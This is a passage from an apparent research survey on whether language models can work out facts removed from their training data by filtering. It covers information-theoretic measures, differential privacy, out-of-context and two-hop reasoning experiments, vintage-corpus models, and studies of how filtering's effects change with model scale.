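Let C be the retained text, X a deleted page and Y the answer to a question about the page. If the result is close to zero, the page would have added almost nothing for readers in V. This may be because they can already work out the answer from C, or because they cannot understand the page. We can distinguish these cases by the size of H_V(Y|C), which is low only if readers can already predict the answer.

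These quantities are averages over many cases, but *Data Checklist* (2024) uses a single-case version to compare how hard individual examples are for a model. It is the logarithm of the ratio between the probability a predictor gives to the true answer with the evidence and the probability a predictor gives to it without the evidence. If a model gives Canberra a probability of 5% with no evidence and 80% after reading a list of embassy addresses, the list is worth log₂(80/5) = 4 bits. If it instead reads a table of city populations and lowers Canberra to 1.25%, the table is worth −2 bits. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that a negative value means the model would have done better to ignore the evidence.

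Of the definitions so far, this one is closest to what a filtering rule needs, because it can give a sensible result for a fact as short as "Canberra". The result still depends slightly on which other questions the fact is grouped with, because the predictors are those that do best on average over a set of questions, and someone has to choose that set. A predictor fitted to all the world's capitals would favour large cities, while one fitted to purpose-built capitals such as Brasília and Washington would assign Canberra a much higher probability.

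Xu and colleagues also prove that researchers can estimate usable information from a sample of cases. The error typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of cases, so four times as many cases would halve it. A more flexible V needs more cases because its predictors can fit chance patterns in the sample.

The definition's main weakness is the phrase "the lowest average surprise that any member of V can achieve". Finzi and colleagues object that V limits only the work a predictor does when it answers, not the work of finding the predictor. Suppose V contained every fast program and all the reviews were encrypted with the same key. One of those programs would contain the matching private key and could read the reviews at once, so the usable information would be high even if nobody could find that program. Xu and colleagues avoid this in their example by choosing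 a V whose members cannot decrypt anything. But the same problem arises with the chess verdict and with any definition that requires only that a good program exist.

### Structure and apparent randomness

Finzi and colleagues propose a measure of their own, which they call epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity". It applies to an observer with a time limit T. Consider all programs P that can calculate probabilities for the data X, and generate similar data, within T. Each gives a two-part description of the data, consisting of the program itself and the bits needed to record the data with the program's help. Let P* be the program that makes the total shortest:

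P* = the P that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The epiplexity, S_T(X) = |P*|, is the length of the program. The time-bounded entropy, H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], measures what still looks random to this observer. A page of coin tosses has almost no epiplexity but high entropy, and a string like 010101… has very little of either. For an observer who lacks the seed, the billion pseudorandom bits have a time-bounded entropy close to a billion bits, although their Shannon entropy is only the 256 bits of the seed.

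In practice nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues train neural networks and estimate epiplexity from how the networks learn. If a network's prediction error keeps falling for a long time, the network is learning a lot of structure. A quick estimate from the error curve is usually several times higher than a more careful one, but the two mostly rank datasets in the same order.

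In a test of entropy and epiplexity on cellular automata, a language model saw a random row of 64 cells and had to predict the row 48 steps later. With Rule 15, which produces a repeating pattern, the model soon learned to predict perfectly, and both measures were low. With Rule 30 it made no progress, so entropy was at its maximum and epiplexity was close to zero. With Rule 54, which produces moving shapes that collide, the error fell slowly and epiplexity was high. An 8-bit table specifies each rule, so all three are equally short, and an ideal reasoner would find nothing random in any of their outputs.

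In another experiment on Rule 54, models that had to predict the final row directly learned more of the moving shapes as their training compute grew. Above a certain amount of compute, a model that wrote out intermediate rows suddenly did better, with a much shorter description of the data, probably because it had learned to run the rule step by step. A reader without enough computing power to simulate the rule may therefore need to know more than one who can simulate it.

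Finzi and colleagues also ran what amounts to a small filtering experiment. They applied four steps of Rule 30 to random rows of 32 cells, hid the first h cells of each starting row, and trained a model to predict the result. The model eventually predicted it as well as possible without seeing the hidden cells in advance, but the computing required grew exponentially with h. We would expect this if the model was testing all 2ʰ possible sets of hidden cells against the parts of the result it had already seen. So the consequences that a filter leaves behind can reveal a missing premise, but the computing required may double with every missing bit. Rule 30 is probably an unusually hard case. When the team hid parts of a table of probabilities instead, the model learned to estimate the hidden probabilities from sequences the table produced, which took far less computing.

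Even the order of the data matters. The team trained some models on chess games with the moves listed before the final position, and others on the same games with the position first. Working out the position from the moves is simple bookkeeping, but guessing the moves from the position is hard. With enough compute, the models that saw the position first learned more structure. They were later better at judging which side was likely to win from a given position, and about as good as the other models at chess puzzles.

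Epiplexity gives a sensible account of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. The rules of chess and the learning method are both short, so by Kolmogorov's measure the trained program contains hardly any information beyond what they contain. For an observer with a realistic T, it contains megabytes of strategy that is not apparent from the rules. Background knowledge can also remove epiplexity. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) gives the example of a simulated market. Someone who sees only the prices has a lot of structure to discover, but most of it may disappear for someone who also has the simulator's source code.

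Epiplexity is poorly suited to deciding whether a particular fact is derivable, because it measures how much structure an observer can extract, and Finzi and colleagues stress that this structure may be irrelevant to any given task. Two collections of text with equal epiplexity might differ completely in what an observer could learn about Canberra from them. The conditional entropy H_T(F | retained text) is a better measure, since it would be low if an observer with limit T could predict F from that text.

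The objection to usable information also partly applies to the formal definition. With a fixed key, P* could have the private key written into it. This would add about 1,024 bits to its length, but the definition would not count the years of computing needed to find the key. The measured values largely avoid this problem because the time limit covers training as well as use, and because they come from networks that someone actually trained.

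### Dwork's impossibility argument

Definitions that name an observer still require someone to list what the observer knows. Work on privacy shows how much can depend on that list. In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a statistical database that they could not have learned without it. Dwork (2006) proved in *Differential Privacy* that no useful database can meet this goal, because of auxiliary information, which is what the observer knows from elsewhere.

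Her example is a database that gives the average heights of women of different nationalities. If it lists the average Lithuanian woman as 66 inches tall, and a reader has heard that Terry Gross, an American radio presenter, is two inches shorter than that average, the reader can work out that Gross is 66 − 2 = 64 inches tall. The reader needs both sources, because the remark alone reveals fairly little about Gross's height and the database, which need not include her, reveals nothing about her in particular.

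The general proof uses the same trick with bits. If a database is useful, it teaches its readers something they could not have predicted. Say that its answers give the bits 0110, and the secret is 1011. Someone who knows both compares them position by position, writes 1 wherever they differ and 0 wherever they agree, and passes on the result, 1101. To a reader without the database, these four bits are as good as random. A reader with the database makes the same comparison between 1101 and 0110 and recovers 1011. Most of the proof deals with answers that are only partly unpredictable, or that the database has deliberately blurred. It establishes that, under some technical conditions, there is always a hint for which

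Pr[success with database and hint] − Pr[success with hint alone] ≥ Δ,

where Δ is close to 1.

Limiting the reader's computing power does not help. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, point out that the attack takes little computation, provided that someone with the full data can find the secret efficiently. This is surprising, because encryption achieves something very like Dalenius's goal against readers with limited computing power. But an encrypted message is useful only to the recipient, who has a key that the eavesdropper lacks, whereas the person a database should inform is also the person it should keep secrets from.

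Dwork and Naor admit that the adversary in their proof is "arguably contrived". The proof requires someone who already knows the secret to encode it for exactly this database. The blog post *cynthia dwork and a brilliant idea* (2015) says Dalenius's goal might be achievable in a closed system, where readers have no information beyond the answers to their queries.

### Differential privacy and training data

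Dwork's response was to promise less. A randomised procedure M, which takes a database and publishes something about it, is ε-differentially private if

Pr[M(D₁) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₂) ∈ S]

for every set S of possible outputs and every two databases D₁ and D₂ that differ in one record. With ε = 0.1, adding or removing one person's record can make any outcome at most about 10.5% more likely.

To achieve this, the database's owner adds random noise to each answer, in proportion to the most that one record could change the answer, divided by ε. Suppose the database has 10,000 Lithuanian women, all between 50 and 80 inches tall. Replacing one woman with another could change the average by at most 30/10,000, or 0.003 inches, so for ε = 0.1 the typical noise is 0.03 inches. The published average is still accurate enough for a reader who has heard the remark about Terry Gross to learn her height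 to within a few hundredths of an inch. Differential privacy allows this, and ensures only that her own record, if she has one, hardly affects whether it happens.

Dwork's impossibility argument carries over to filtering quite well in one respect. The retained text corresponds to the database, and the model corresponds to the reader. The developer wants the model to learn biology from the text without learning the medicine that biology implies, and no key separates a model that should learn from one that should not. Auxiliary information can come from a user's prompt, a search engine or a page that the filter missed. A model with no tools that gets only simple questions is close to a closed system, so a promise about what it can derive is easier to keep than if the same model had internet access.

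However, the theorem shows only that a suitable hint exists, not that a model could recover any particular deleted fact. Whoever makes the hint must know the secret. Without such a hint, a model could still only guess at Alexa Wilkins's sandwich. To know whether real models could derive real facts, a developer has to find out which hints are available.

Differential privacy fits training data less well, because it protects records, while a filter is meant to remove facts. The guarantee weakens quickly when a fact appears in many records. For c records, the factor e^ε becomes e^(εc), so with ε = 0.1 it is about 2.7 for ten documents and about 22,000 for a hundred, which is no protection. Dwork intended this, since the purpose of a statistical database is to teach people about large groups. A differentially private training method could keep a model from learning about a sandwich mentioned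 in one post, but it would still let the model learn from thousands of pages that water boils at 100 °C or that Canberra is the capital of Australia.

A filter protects the documents it deletes better than differential privacy does. If it judges each document separately and always discards a certain page, the trained model is the same whether or not the page was in the corpus, so ε for that page is zero. But this guarantee does not cover the facts on the page, which the model may still output for the same reason that the reader could work out Terry Gross's height when she was not in the database.

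Dwork made progress by replacing an absolute promise with a comparison, and researchers can do the same for filtering. They can train two copies of a model, one with the documents about F and one without, and measure how much more often the first gets F right. If both do equally well, and better than chance, then deleting the documents did not keep F from that model, given its tools and budget. A larger model trained on the same two sets of text might give a different result.

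## Can language models work out discoveries missing from their training text?

When a model gets a deleted fact right, it may have worked the fact out, or the filter may have missed a page that states it. Researchers can rule out a missed page by testing the model on a fact they invented. *Connecting the Dots* replaced the name Paris with an invented code name, "City 50337", which no earlier text had connected with the city.

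### Clues in separate documents

The researchers gave code names to Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving the city's distance or direction from a known city at least 2,000 kilometres away. Three distances are usually enough to fix a point on a globe, because circles drawn around two cities cross in at most two places and a third distance rules one out. Anyone with an atlas could have found the five cities from a small fraction of the statements.

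The researchers trained ten copies of the model and asked each which city a code name stood for. The copies answered correctly 56% of the time on average. Their estimates of distances to other faraway cities were off by about 283 kilometres. They may have made up for this error by guessing famous places, and a code name for a small town would probably have been much harder to identify.

Another task used biased coins, with each document reporting only individual flips. It takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time, so the model had to combine evidence from many documents. The models seldom stated the bias correctly, but those trained on the 80% coin gave "80%" a higher probability than those trained on the 70% coin did. The researchers could use these probabilities to tell which coin a model had seen for 22 of 24 copies of GPT-3.5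 and all eight copies of GPT-4.

The models also learned arithmetic functions from pairs of inputs and outputs, with each function labelled by a random string of letters. They could often write out a simple rule such as "add 14", but struggled with rules that combined multiplication and addition. When the documents mixed two functions without naming them, the models were only somewhat better than chance at identifying the two functions.

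GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the same documents in its prompt instead of training it on them, and it failed almost completely on the cities and coins. Writing out its reasoning would probably have helped, but the researchers didn't allow it. Still, the result suggests that the fine-tuned models drew their conclusions during training, not when someone asked the question. A model can therefore hold a conclusion that appears in no document before anyone asks for it.

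This is an obstacle for filtering, but the experiment made the inference unusually easy. The training data contained thousands of clean clues about each city, while a real corpus might hold a few, scattered among unrelated pages. The model had also already learned a great deal about Paris and only had to connect the city with a code name. The researchers doubted that the models of 2024 could make inferences complex enough to matter for safety. However, GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave to both, and both models are now several generations old.

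Models can also use scattered text to work out which sources to believe. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) discusses earlier experiments in which models trained on text that agreed with a reliable source and contradicted an unreliable one, then absorbed more from the reliable source. It calls this abduction, because a source's reliability is a hypothesis that explains why its claims keep turning out right. A model might settle a contradiction in its corpus the same way, for instance by discounting a website's claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia if the site is wrong about many other things.

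### Joining two facts

Swanson's fish-oil hypothesis required joining two facts from separate articles. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested whether language models can do this with invented facts. One document might say that Russ is married to Hay, and another that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The model must then say where Russ's spouse was born.

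They made 693 such chains and fine-tuned four models on the single facts. For 450 of the chains, the training also included the two-step question and its answer, to teach the models the task. On the other 243, the models recalled the single facts almost perfectly, and they could usually answer the two-step question if they first wrote down the intermediate fact, such as that Russ's spouse was Hay. When they had to answer immediately, they did no better than chance.

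Balesni and colleagues suggest that this comes from the way a model stores facts. The model has learned to output "Hay" when given "Russ", and to output "Showing" when given "Hay", but the internal form of "Hay" as an output may not work as an input. Writing the name down avoids the problem because the model then processes it as input, like any other word.

The models did, however, have some success when both facts appeared in one training document or in the prompt. They also had some success when only one of the facts was invented. For example, Llama 3 8B, a small open model, was trained on the fact that a fictional person's favourite programming language was Scala, then asked who created her favourite language. It answered about 20% of such questions correctly without writing out intermediate steps. It could recall only about 65% of the real-world facts involved, so even combining the facts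 perfectly would have produced a score of about 65%.

Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models from scratch instead of adding facts at the end of training. The training text contained biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with one friend and one enemy. For some of these people, it also contained joined facts, such as the birthday of a person's friend. The models correctly answered up to 76% of new two-step questions about people in this group. For people who appeared only in separate biographies, they scored 1 or 2% under all nine training recipes, even in cases where they got 97% of the single facts right.

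Karmim and colleagues conclude that a person must appear in joined contexts during pretraining before a model can silently join facts about them. Llama 3 still achieved 20% on chains about fictional programmers, whom nobody had ever written about. The link in those chains was Scala, and Llama 3's training text probably included many sentences that join facts about Scala, so a familiar linking item may be enough. Size might also explain part of the difference, since the largest model that Karmim and colleagues tested had 774 million parameters, about a tenth as many as Llama 3 8B.

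Training text can teach a model how to combine facts as well as the facts themselves. In *Understanding the Role of Reasoning Data in Pretraining* (2026), models trained on a mixture of plain facts and worked examples of multi-step reasoning did better than models trained on either alone. Each test question required at least one fact that had never appeared in a reasoning example. A larger share of plain facts helped with longer chains of reasoning.

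Most of these experiments stop the model from writing out its reasoning, and this is the condition that matters for a filtering rule. Ordinary users let a model write at length, so a developer who tested only immediate answers would classify as underivable many facts that anyone could get by asking the model to think step by step. However, the model can write down only premises that it can recall. It could easily recall that Russ married Hay, but it would have great difficulty recalling 122 separate coin flips.

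### Models that know nothing after a certain date

Tests that use invented facts rule out memorization, but they are trivial. Looking up a spouse's birthplace, for example, takes no insight. Real discoveries are harder to test because modern training text is full of them. A vintage language model avoids this problem because it is trained only on text published before a chosen date. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed what is now called the Einstein test, which would train a model on human knowledge up to 1911 and check whether it can produce general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

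What the test measures depends heavily on when the corpus ends. In 1907, Einstein conceived and published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, so a corpus that ended in 1911 would already contain what many people consider the hardest step. The test would still be very demanding, but it would mostly examine whether the model could find the right mathematics. The corpus would have to end by 1906 to test whether the model could come up with the idea itself.

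Michael Hla's Machina Mirabilis (2026), a model with 3.3 billion parameters, has an earlier cutoff. It was trained on about 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900, which excludes both relativity and quantum theory. Hla's prompts described experimental results and thought experiments that physicists now regard as decisive, such as how light knocks electrons out of metal, and asked the model to explain them. Many of its answers were confused, but in a few striking ones it suggested that light comes in definite quantities of energy, and that gravity and acceleration are equivalent within a small region.

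These prompts supplied much of what was missing. In 1900 nobody knew which of hundreds of odd results would overturn physics, and choosing the right ones took years. The old books also contained some of the answer, because Newton had described light as a stream of particles, and nineteenth-century authors often discussed his theory in order to reject it. In 1905 Einstein proposed something more exact, that the energy of each quantum is proportional to the frequency of the light. The model perhaps reached F with help if F is "light comes in packets", but its sentence about definite quantities falls well short if F is Einstein's equation.

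A modern language model helped prepare Hla's training material and graded the vintage model's answers, so modern knowledge also entered that way. A grader that knows the right theory can pass some of it on through its marks. On a scale from 0 to 5, each mark can convey up to log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, so a few thousand marks could in principle convey far more information than is needed to write down Einstein's equation. How much gets through depends on whether the graded questions concern the discovery itself. Hla did not claim that his model had rediscovered modern physics, and he was unsure whether its best answers showed understanding or just well-chosen phrases.

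In April 2026 Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford released a larger vintage model called talkie, which has 13 billion parameters and was trained on about 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931. They also trained a model of the same design on modern web text. The two were about equally good at basic language understanding and working with numbers, but talkie did worse on tests of knowledge. Leaving out questions that nobody could have answered in 1930 closed roughly half the gap. Errors in scanned books probably explain some of the rest.

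Talkie cannot take the Einstein test, because general relativity was fifteen years old by the end of 1930. Its developers could still test it on later inventions, and they tried computer programming. They put a few short programs in the prompt and asked for new ones. Talkie solved only very simple problems, usually with a single line or a small change to an example. In one of its better answers, it took a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter along the alphabet and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This shows at least some grasp of what it means to undo an operation.

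The developers also found that later facts had leaked into the training text. An earlier, smaller version had learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and talkie itself has learned something about the Second World War and the division of Germany afterwards. Such facts can come from a modern introduction to an old book, or from a book with the wrong date in the catalogue. They got in even though the developers were looking for such text, and a date is much easier to check than whether a page contains hazardous knowledge. The developers too used a modern model to judge answers when they trained talkie to hold conversations, and after this training one early version wrote lists in the style of a modern website.

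### What a failure can show

Leaks and helpful prompts make a vintage model's successes hard to interpret. Its failures are also hard to interpret, because they may come from the model's general weakness rather than from anything missing in the text.

A common rule of thumb, from research that DeepMind published in 2022, is that a model should have about 20 tokens of training text per parameter. Talkie has 20, and Machina Mirabilis has about seven. Developers of modern models can go far beyond 20 because they have trillions of tokens, but there is much less digitised text from before 1900. This makes it hard to build a vintage model as capable as today's best models, so nobody knows what such a model would work out from the physics of 1900.

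The number of attempts also matters. If a model fails 100 times in a row, we can be about 95% confident that its chance of success on each attempt is below 3%. But even a 1% chance can be enough to produce the discovery if someone can check the answers and keep trying.

A comparison task would make a model's failure to derive relativity from a vintage corpus more informative. Suppose researchers removed every statement of Kepler's laws from the corpus but left Newton's mechanics, from which a good student can derive them. If the model could not recover Kepler's laws, its failure with relativity would not show that relativity is especially hard to derive. If it recovered them easily but failed thousands of times with relativity, there would be some reason to think relativity is much harder for that kind of model to derive. This finding would apply only to the reasoner tested, since a model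 with ten times the capacity might succeed with the same text.

### Can a model form new axioms?

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that making language models larger will not be enough. The title refers to a diagram that Einstein drew in a letter to Maurice Solovine. In the diagram, a scientist jumps from sense experience to axioms, then deduces consequences to test against experience. Zahavy thinks that language models can learn patterns from data and are quickly mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the jump.

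Zahavy's argument rests on the history of general relativity. Before 1915, Newton's theory of gravity fitted almost every measurement. Experimenters had shown that a body's resistance to acceleration matches its weight to about one part in a billion, as Newton's theory assumed. The main anomaly was a small drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had tried to explain with an unseen planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had hardly any error to reduce, and so no reason to rebuild physics. Zahavy adds that a system looking for the shortest description of the data would sooner have added a planet than curved space and time. No one could have deduced general relativity's axioms either, because deduction starts from axioms.

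Zahavy thinks a modern language model could plausibly derive general relativity if someone gave it Einstein's physical assumptions. It might even correct the mistake Einstein made in 1913 with the mathematician Marcel Grossmann. They came close to the right equations but abandoned them because they wrongly believed that the equations did not reduce to Newton's law for weak gravity, and Einstein took two more years to recover. Zahavy also thinks a model could notice that Newton's absolute time conflicts with Maxwell's theory of light, but he doubts that it could choose the new principles that resolve such a conflict. Einstein did this by imagining physical situations, and Zahavy proposes giving AI systems realistic simulations of the physical world so that they can do something similar.

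The point about prediction error is less convincing than it looks, because a language model learns to predict text, not the positions of planets. To predict what physicists write, it has to learn something about how they respond to puzzles, including coincidences that the accepted theory allows but does not explain. One such coincidence in Newton's theory was the exact match between weight and resistance to acceleration, which Einstein made a starting point. The old literature also contains many examples of bold new principles. In 1870 the mathematician William Clifford suggested that matter might be nothing but small regions of curved space. A model trained on text from before 1907 would therefore have had the clue and some useful precedents, though this doesn't show that it would have put them together.

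Someone could also try to replace the jump with a search. If a model can deduce consequences, it can propose many sets of axioms, work out what each implies for Mercury, and keep those that yield the missing 43 arcseconds per century and agree with Newton elsewhere. But ten independent choices with a hundred options each give 10²⁰ sets, and deriving an orbit from even one may take a lot of work. The search becomes possible only if the model can judge well which axioms are worth trying, and that ability is close to what Zahavy means by a jump. This reply therefore replaces the claim that models are "incapable" with a question about B and K, but it does not prove that any realistic budget would be enough.

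Zahavy's appeal to physical imagination is harder to assess. Einstein's best-known thought experiment, in which a person falling freely feels no weight, fits into one sentence, and students follow it easily from a book, but they also know from experience what falling is like. Nobody has shown whether a reasoner who knows falling only from descriptions could think of the example.

The evidence so far partly supports Zahavy. In Zhang's invented worlds, leading models often fell back on ordinary physics when the observations called for different laws. Proposing a new axiom requires overcoming that habit, but people have it too, as astronomers showed when they spent decades looking for the extra planet. Recent mathematical results by AI systems do not settle the matter either, because a proof starts from accepted axioms, and Zahavy already grants that models can deduce.

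AInstein, a test that Shambhavi Mishra and colleagues published in 2025, concerns a more ordinary kind of invention. They extracted the problem that each of 1,214 machine-learning papers solved, and asked models to propose and revise solutions without searching the literature. The models produced workable solutions and occasionally original ones, but the results depended heavily on how the problem was presented. A language model did most of the judging, and some of the papers may have been in the models' training data. More importantly, someone had already identified each problem, and solving it rarely required giving up a basic principle. The results therefore show that models can sometimes solve problems that other people have identified, which is useful in science and which Zahavy does not deny.

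### The frontier of plausible statements

Most discoveries are much smaller than general relativity. Uzunoglu and colleagues offer a theory of how often a model should make them. They divide unseen statements into a frontier, which the data make plausible but don't settle, and an arbitrary remainder. For example, a statement describing a new compound of familiar elements in sensible proportions might lie on the frontier, while a statement about what Alexa Wilkins ate for lunch belongs to the remainder.

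Their main result puts a ceiling on the probability that a model gives, on average, to true statements on the frontier. The ceiling is the sum of three terms, multiplied by β, the highest chance that any frontier statement has of being true. The terms are the share of training statements that appear exactly once, the model's calibration error (how far its probabilities depart from real frequencies), and a small allowance for luck in sampling. If 20% of the statements appear once, the calibration error is 5%, and β is one half, the ceiling is ½ × 25%, or 12.5%, ignoring the allowance for luck.

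The reasoning resembles Kalai and Vempala's argument about invented lunches, except that some of the probability a calibrated model leaves for unseen statements goes to discoveries as well as falsehoods. There is also a floor, which depends on α, the lowest chance that a frontier statement is true, and on the share of the model's guesses that are on the frontier. With α at 10% and half of the guesses on the frontier, the floor in this example is 0.1 × 0.5 × 15%, or 0.75%. The gap between 0.75% and 12.5% is wide, and Uzunoglu and colleagues admit that α and β are hard to estimate in practice.

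The researchers tested the theory on materials by training two open models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b, on a November 2024 copy of a public database and asking them to name materials that first appeared in the September 2025 copy. Each prompt gave the elements, some properties, and a description of the crystal with the atoms' identities removed. The researchers kept the number of training examples fixed but varied how many had a combination of elements found in no other example. Within 16 attempts, gpt-oss-20b found the exact formula for 21.3% of the test materials when no combination was unique, and for 27.8% when every combination was.

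To test whether unique combinations increase discoveries simply by making the data more varied, the researchers used the same 5,000 combinations in every training set of 10,000 examples and changed only how many occurred once. Discoveries still increased as that number rose, but the trend disappeared when they repeated the later stage of training three or five times. The theory predicts something like this, because the models with the most unique examples had also become worse calibrated.

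In the genomics experiment, the models had to find a small edit to a piece of DNA that would change its activity in three cell types by stated amounts. They trained on 20,000 examples and then on 4,000 more with written reasoning. Both models made steadily more discoveries as the share of examples with no close relative in the training set rose from zero to 100%. Training on genomics alone helped little with materials, although adding genomics examples to the materials data sometimes helped slightly.

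"Discovery" has a rather narrow meaning here. The prompt told the model that a material with certain elements and properties existed, and any one of 16 answers could earn the credit. When the prompt gave only the list of elements, the score of the best version of gpt-oss-20b fell from 27.8% to 13.9%. The researchers also added reasoning that a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, had written while it could see the answer. Half of that reasoning raised the score to 56.4%, and all of it raised the score to 97.3%. As with Hla's prompts, the result depends greatly on how much of the solution the prompt supplies. On the other hand, the scoring gave no credit for a different formula that might also have satisfied the request.

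The theory assumes that each document makes one statement and that the training data contain nothing false, and no web corpus comes close to meeting either assumption. It also describes all unseen truths collectively, so a developer cannot use it to determine whether a particular deleted fact lies on the frontier. It defines the frontier by how probable statements are given the data, regardless of how much computation is needed to work out those probabilities. It therefore treats the factors of RSA-2048 as settled, as do theories of knowledge that assume logical omniscience.

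## How does the boundary move as models improve?

Developers often reuse training data, so a filter they apply today may affect several models, each more capable than the last. Later models might easily work out facts that the first could not. To measure how quickly this ability improves, researchers have trained models of different sizes on the same filtered text and tested individual models at many points during training.

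### What filtered models lost

*Deep Ignorance*, from August 2025, compares 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Its stronger filter discarded about 8% of the pretraining documents to remove hazardous biology. The filtered models knew much less about that subject than an unfiltered model, and did about as well on other subjects. They were also harder to retrain than models whose developers had suppressed the knowledge after training. Suppression after training usually fails within a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, but the filtered models showed substantial resistance through 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens, of text on the missing subject.

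The filtered models still did well on questions about the removed information when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. The questions were meant to be easy for anyone who had the passage, so this tested reading more than derivation. But a filtered model with a search tool could often find such a passage.

Chen and colleagues reported a smaller effect the same month. Filtering lowered their model's score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since random guessing would score 25%, the model's margin above chance fell by a third, from 8.7 points to 5.8. Scores on harmless tests did not fall significantly.

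### What a multiple-choice score can show

The remaining 5.8 points may come from some combination of documents the filter missed, answers the model worked out from the general chemistry and biology it kept, and skill at taking tests. Test-taking skill is a bigger problem than it may seem, because *Deep Ignorance* found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the biology part of the same benchmark.

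Its researchers therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each possible answer separately, without the full list of options. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance.

This is good evidence that the models could not recall the answers, but weak evidence that they could not derive them. The test measured which answer the model gave the highest probability immediately after the question, with no written reasoning. Without written reasoning, Balesni and colleagues' models failed to combine two facts that they could recall almost perfectly. A test of derivation would let the model write at length, and would compare its results on questions whose answers follow from the retained text with its results on questions about arbitrary details. If a filtered model did much better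 on the first kind, it would probably be working the answers out. Neither experiment made this comparison.

### Two trends that seem to conflict

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, published by Neil Rathi and Alec Radford in January 2026, removed medical content from the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. Rathi and Radford calculated that an unfiltered model could predict medical text as well as their largest filtered model with about 1/7,000 of the training compute. This fraction shrank steadily as model size increased, so filtering impaired the larger models proportionally more.

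The figure of 7,000 makes the loss of ability seem larger than it is, because prediction error falls slowly as computing grows. If error fell by 10% with each tenfold increase in computing, a 7,000-fold difference would make the error about 50% higher. Even so, the largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

Removing whole documents instead of single tokens gave a ratio of only about 30. A document filter misses medical remarks in pages about other subjects, and models can learn from them. Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from phrases quoted in English pages.

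Marosi and Antal (2026) also report, in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, that their models relearned medicine quickly. Fine-tuning restored the performance of the unfiltered model with less than 0.2% as many tokens as pretraining, and this share fell as the models grew. This is puzzling, because if filtering takes more away from a larger model, one might expect that model to need more data to recover.

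### Measuring what the rest of the corpus teaches

Marosi and Antal explain both trends with one account. They developed it mainly using chess, where they could define a skill exactly. A player whose king is under attack is in check, and must move the king, capture the attacker or block the attack. A player is in check in about 7% of the positions in their game records.

Their models read records of games and learn to predict each move. Normally, training corrects every prediction. Target thinning corrects only a fraction f of the predictions of replies to check, although the model still reads every move. With f = 1 the training is ordinary, and with f = 0 it never corrects a prediction of a reply to check.

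Models also differ in how much chess they have learned in general, so Marosi and Antal compare them at the same background loss, L, which is the prediction error on all the other positions, measured in nats. At 2.8 nats, a model gives the move actually played a probability of about 6% on average (geometric mean), and at 1.85 nats about 16%. A model's background loss falls as it trains, and larger models can reach lower values.

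The measure of the skill is the probability that the model gives to legal replies, divided by the probability it gives to moves that leave the king open to capture. Call this ratio the odds. Marosi and Antal propose that

odds(L, f) = f × odds(L, 1) + (1 − f) × odds(L, 0).

They then define corpus support, τ, by

τ / (1 + τ) = odds(L, 0) / odds(L, 1).

Corpus support expresses how much the rest of the training data teaches the skill, in units of what the skill's own examples add. Combining the two formulas gives

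odds(L, f) / odds(L, 1) = (f + τ) / (1 + τ).

Suppose that at some value of L the fully trained model has odds of 20 and the model with f = 0 has odds of 2. Then τ / (1 + τ) is 0.1, and τ is about 0.11. A model that kept 30% of the corrections should have odds of 0.3 × 20 + 0.7 × 2 = 7.4, which is 37% of the full odds. If that model learned nothing about replying to check from the rest of the corpus, it would have only 30% of the full odds.

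The formula is precise for one chess skill but only a rough guide elsewhere. For chess, Marosi and Antal used only the two extreme models to find τ, then predicted the odds of 15 models in between with a typical error of about 4%. Without corpus support, the typical error was a factor of 2.5. In other fields the same method was typically wrong by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.2, and by a factor of more than five for one skill in matching brackets. It did better there once they fitted extra parameters to the results.

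### How one account gives both trends

In the chess models, corpus support (τ) fell from about 0.15 at a background loss of 2.8 nats to about 0.015 at 1.85. Over the same range, the odds of the fully trained model, which had the skill's own examples, grew about fivefold, while those of the model without corrections grew by half, so the gap between them widened. These odds pool all the test positions, which makes the change look milder than the fall in τ.

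At a given background loss, model size made almost no difference to corpus support. Filtering hurts larger models more because they reach a lower background loss, and the effect grows as that loss falls.

To explain the second trend, Marosi and Antal gave the corrections to models that had trained without them. They counted the tokens each model then needed to reach a set level of skill, as a share of the number a same-sized model would need from scratch. The best predictor of this share was how far past that level a fully trained model would be at the same background loss. For each extra unit of log odds past the level, which multiplies the odds by about 2.7, the share fell about tenfold in both chess and web text.

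General progress therefore widens the gap between a model that lacks certain examples and the same model with them, because it raises the level the model would have reached with those examples. It also supplies most of what the model needs to close the gap. A professional violinist who has never played the viola is further behind a professional violist than one beginner is behind another, but needs far fewer lessons to catch up.

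Marosi and Antal did not test medicine, so their explanation of Rathi and Radford's results is an inference. One of their own results also fits that explanation poorly. When they removed all documents on astronomy, on the programming language Rust or in Chinese from the training data of models with 20 to 300 million parameters, the share of data needed to relearn half of what was lost showed no trend with model size.

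### Replies to check and closing rings

Target thinning is an imperfect substitute for filtering because the withheld answers remain in the text. Even when a model's prediction of the reply to a check goes uncorrected, the model still receives the actual reply as input and uses it to predict what happens next. Only filtering out whole games or documents removes the information.

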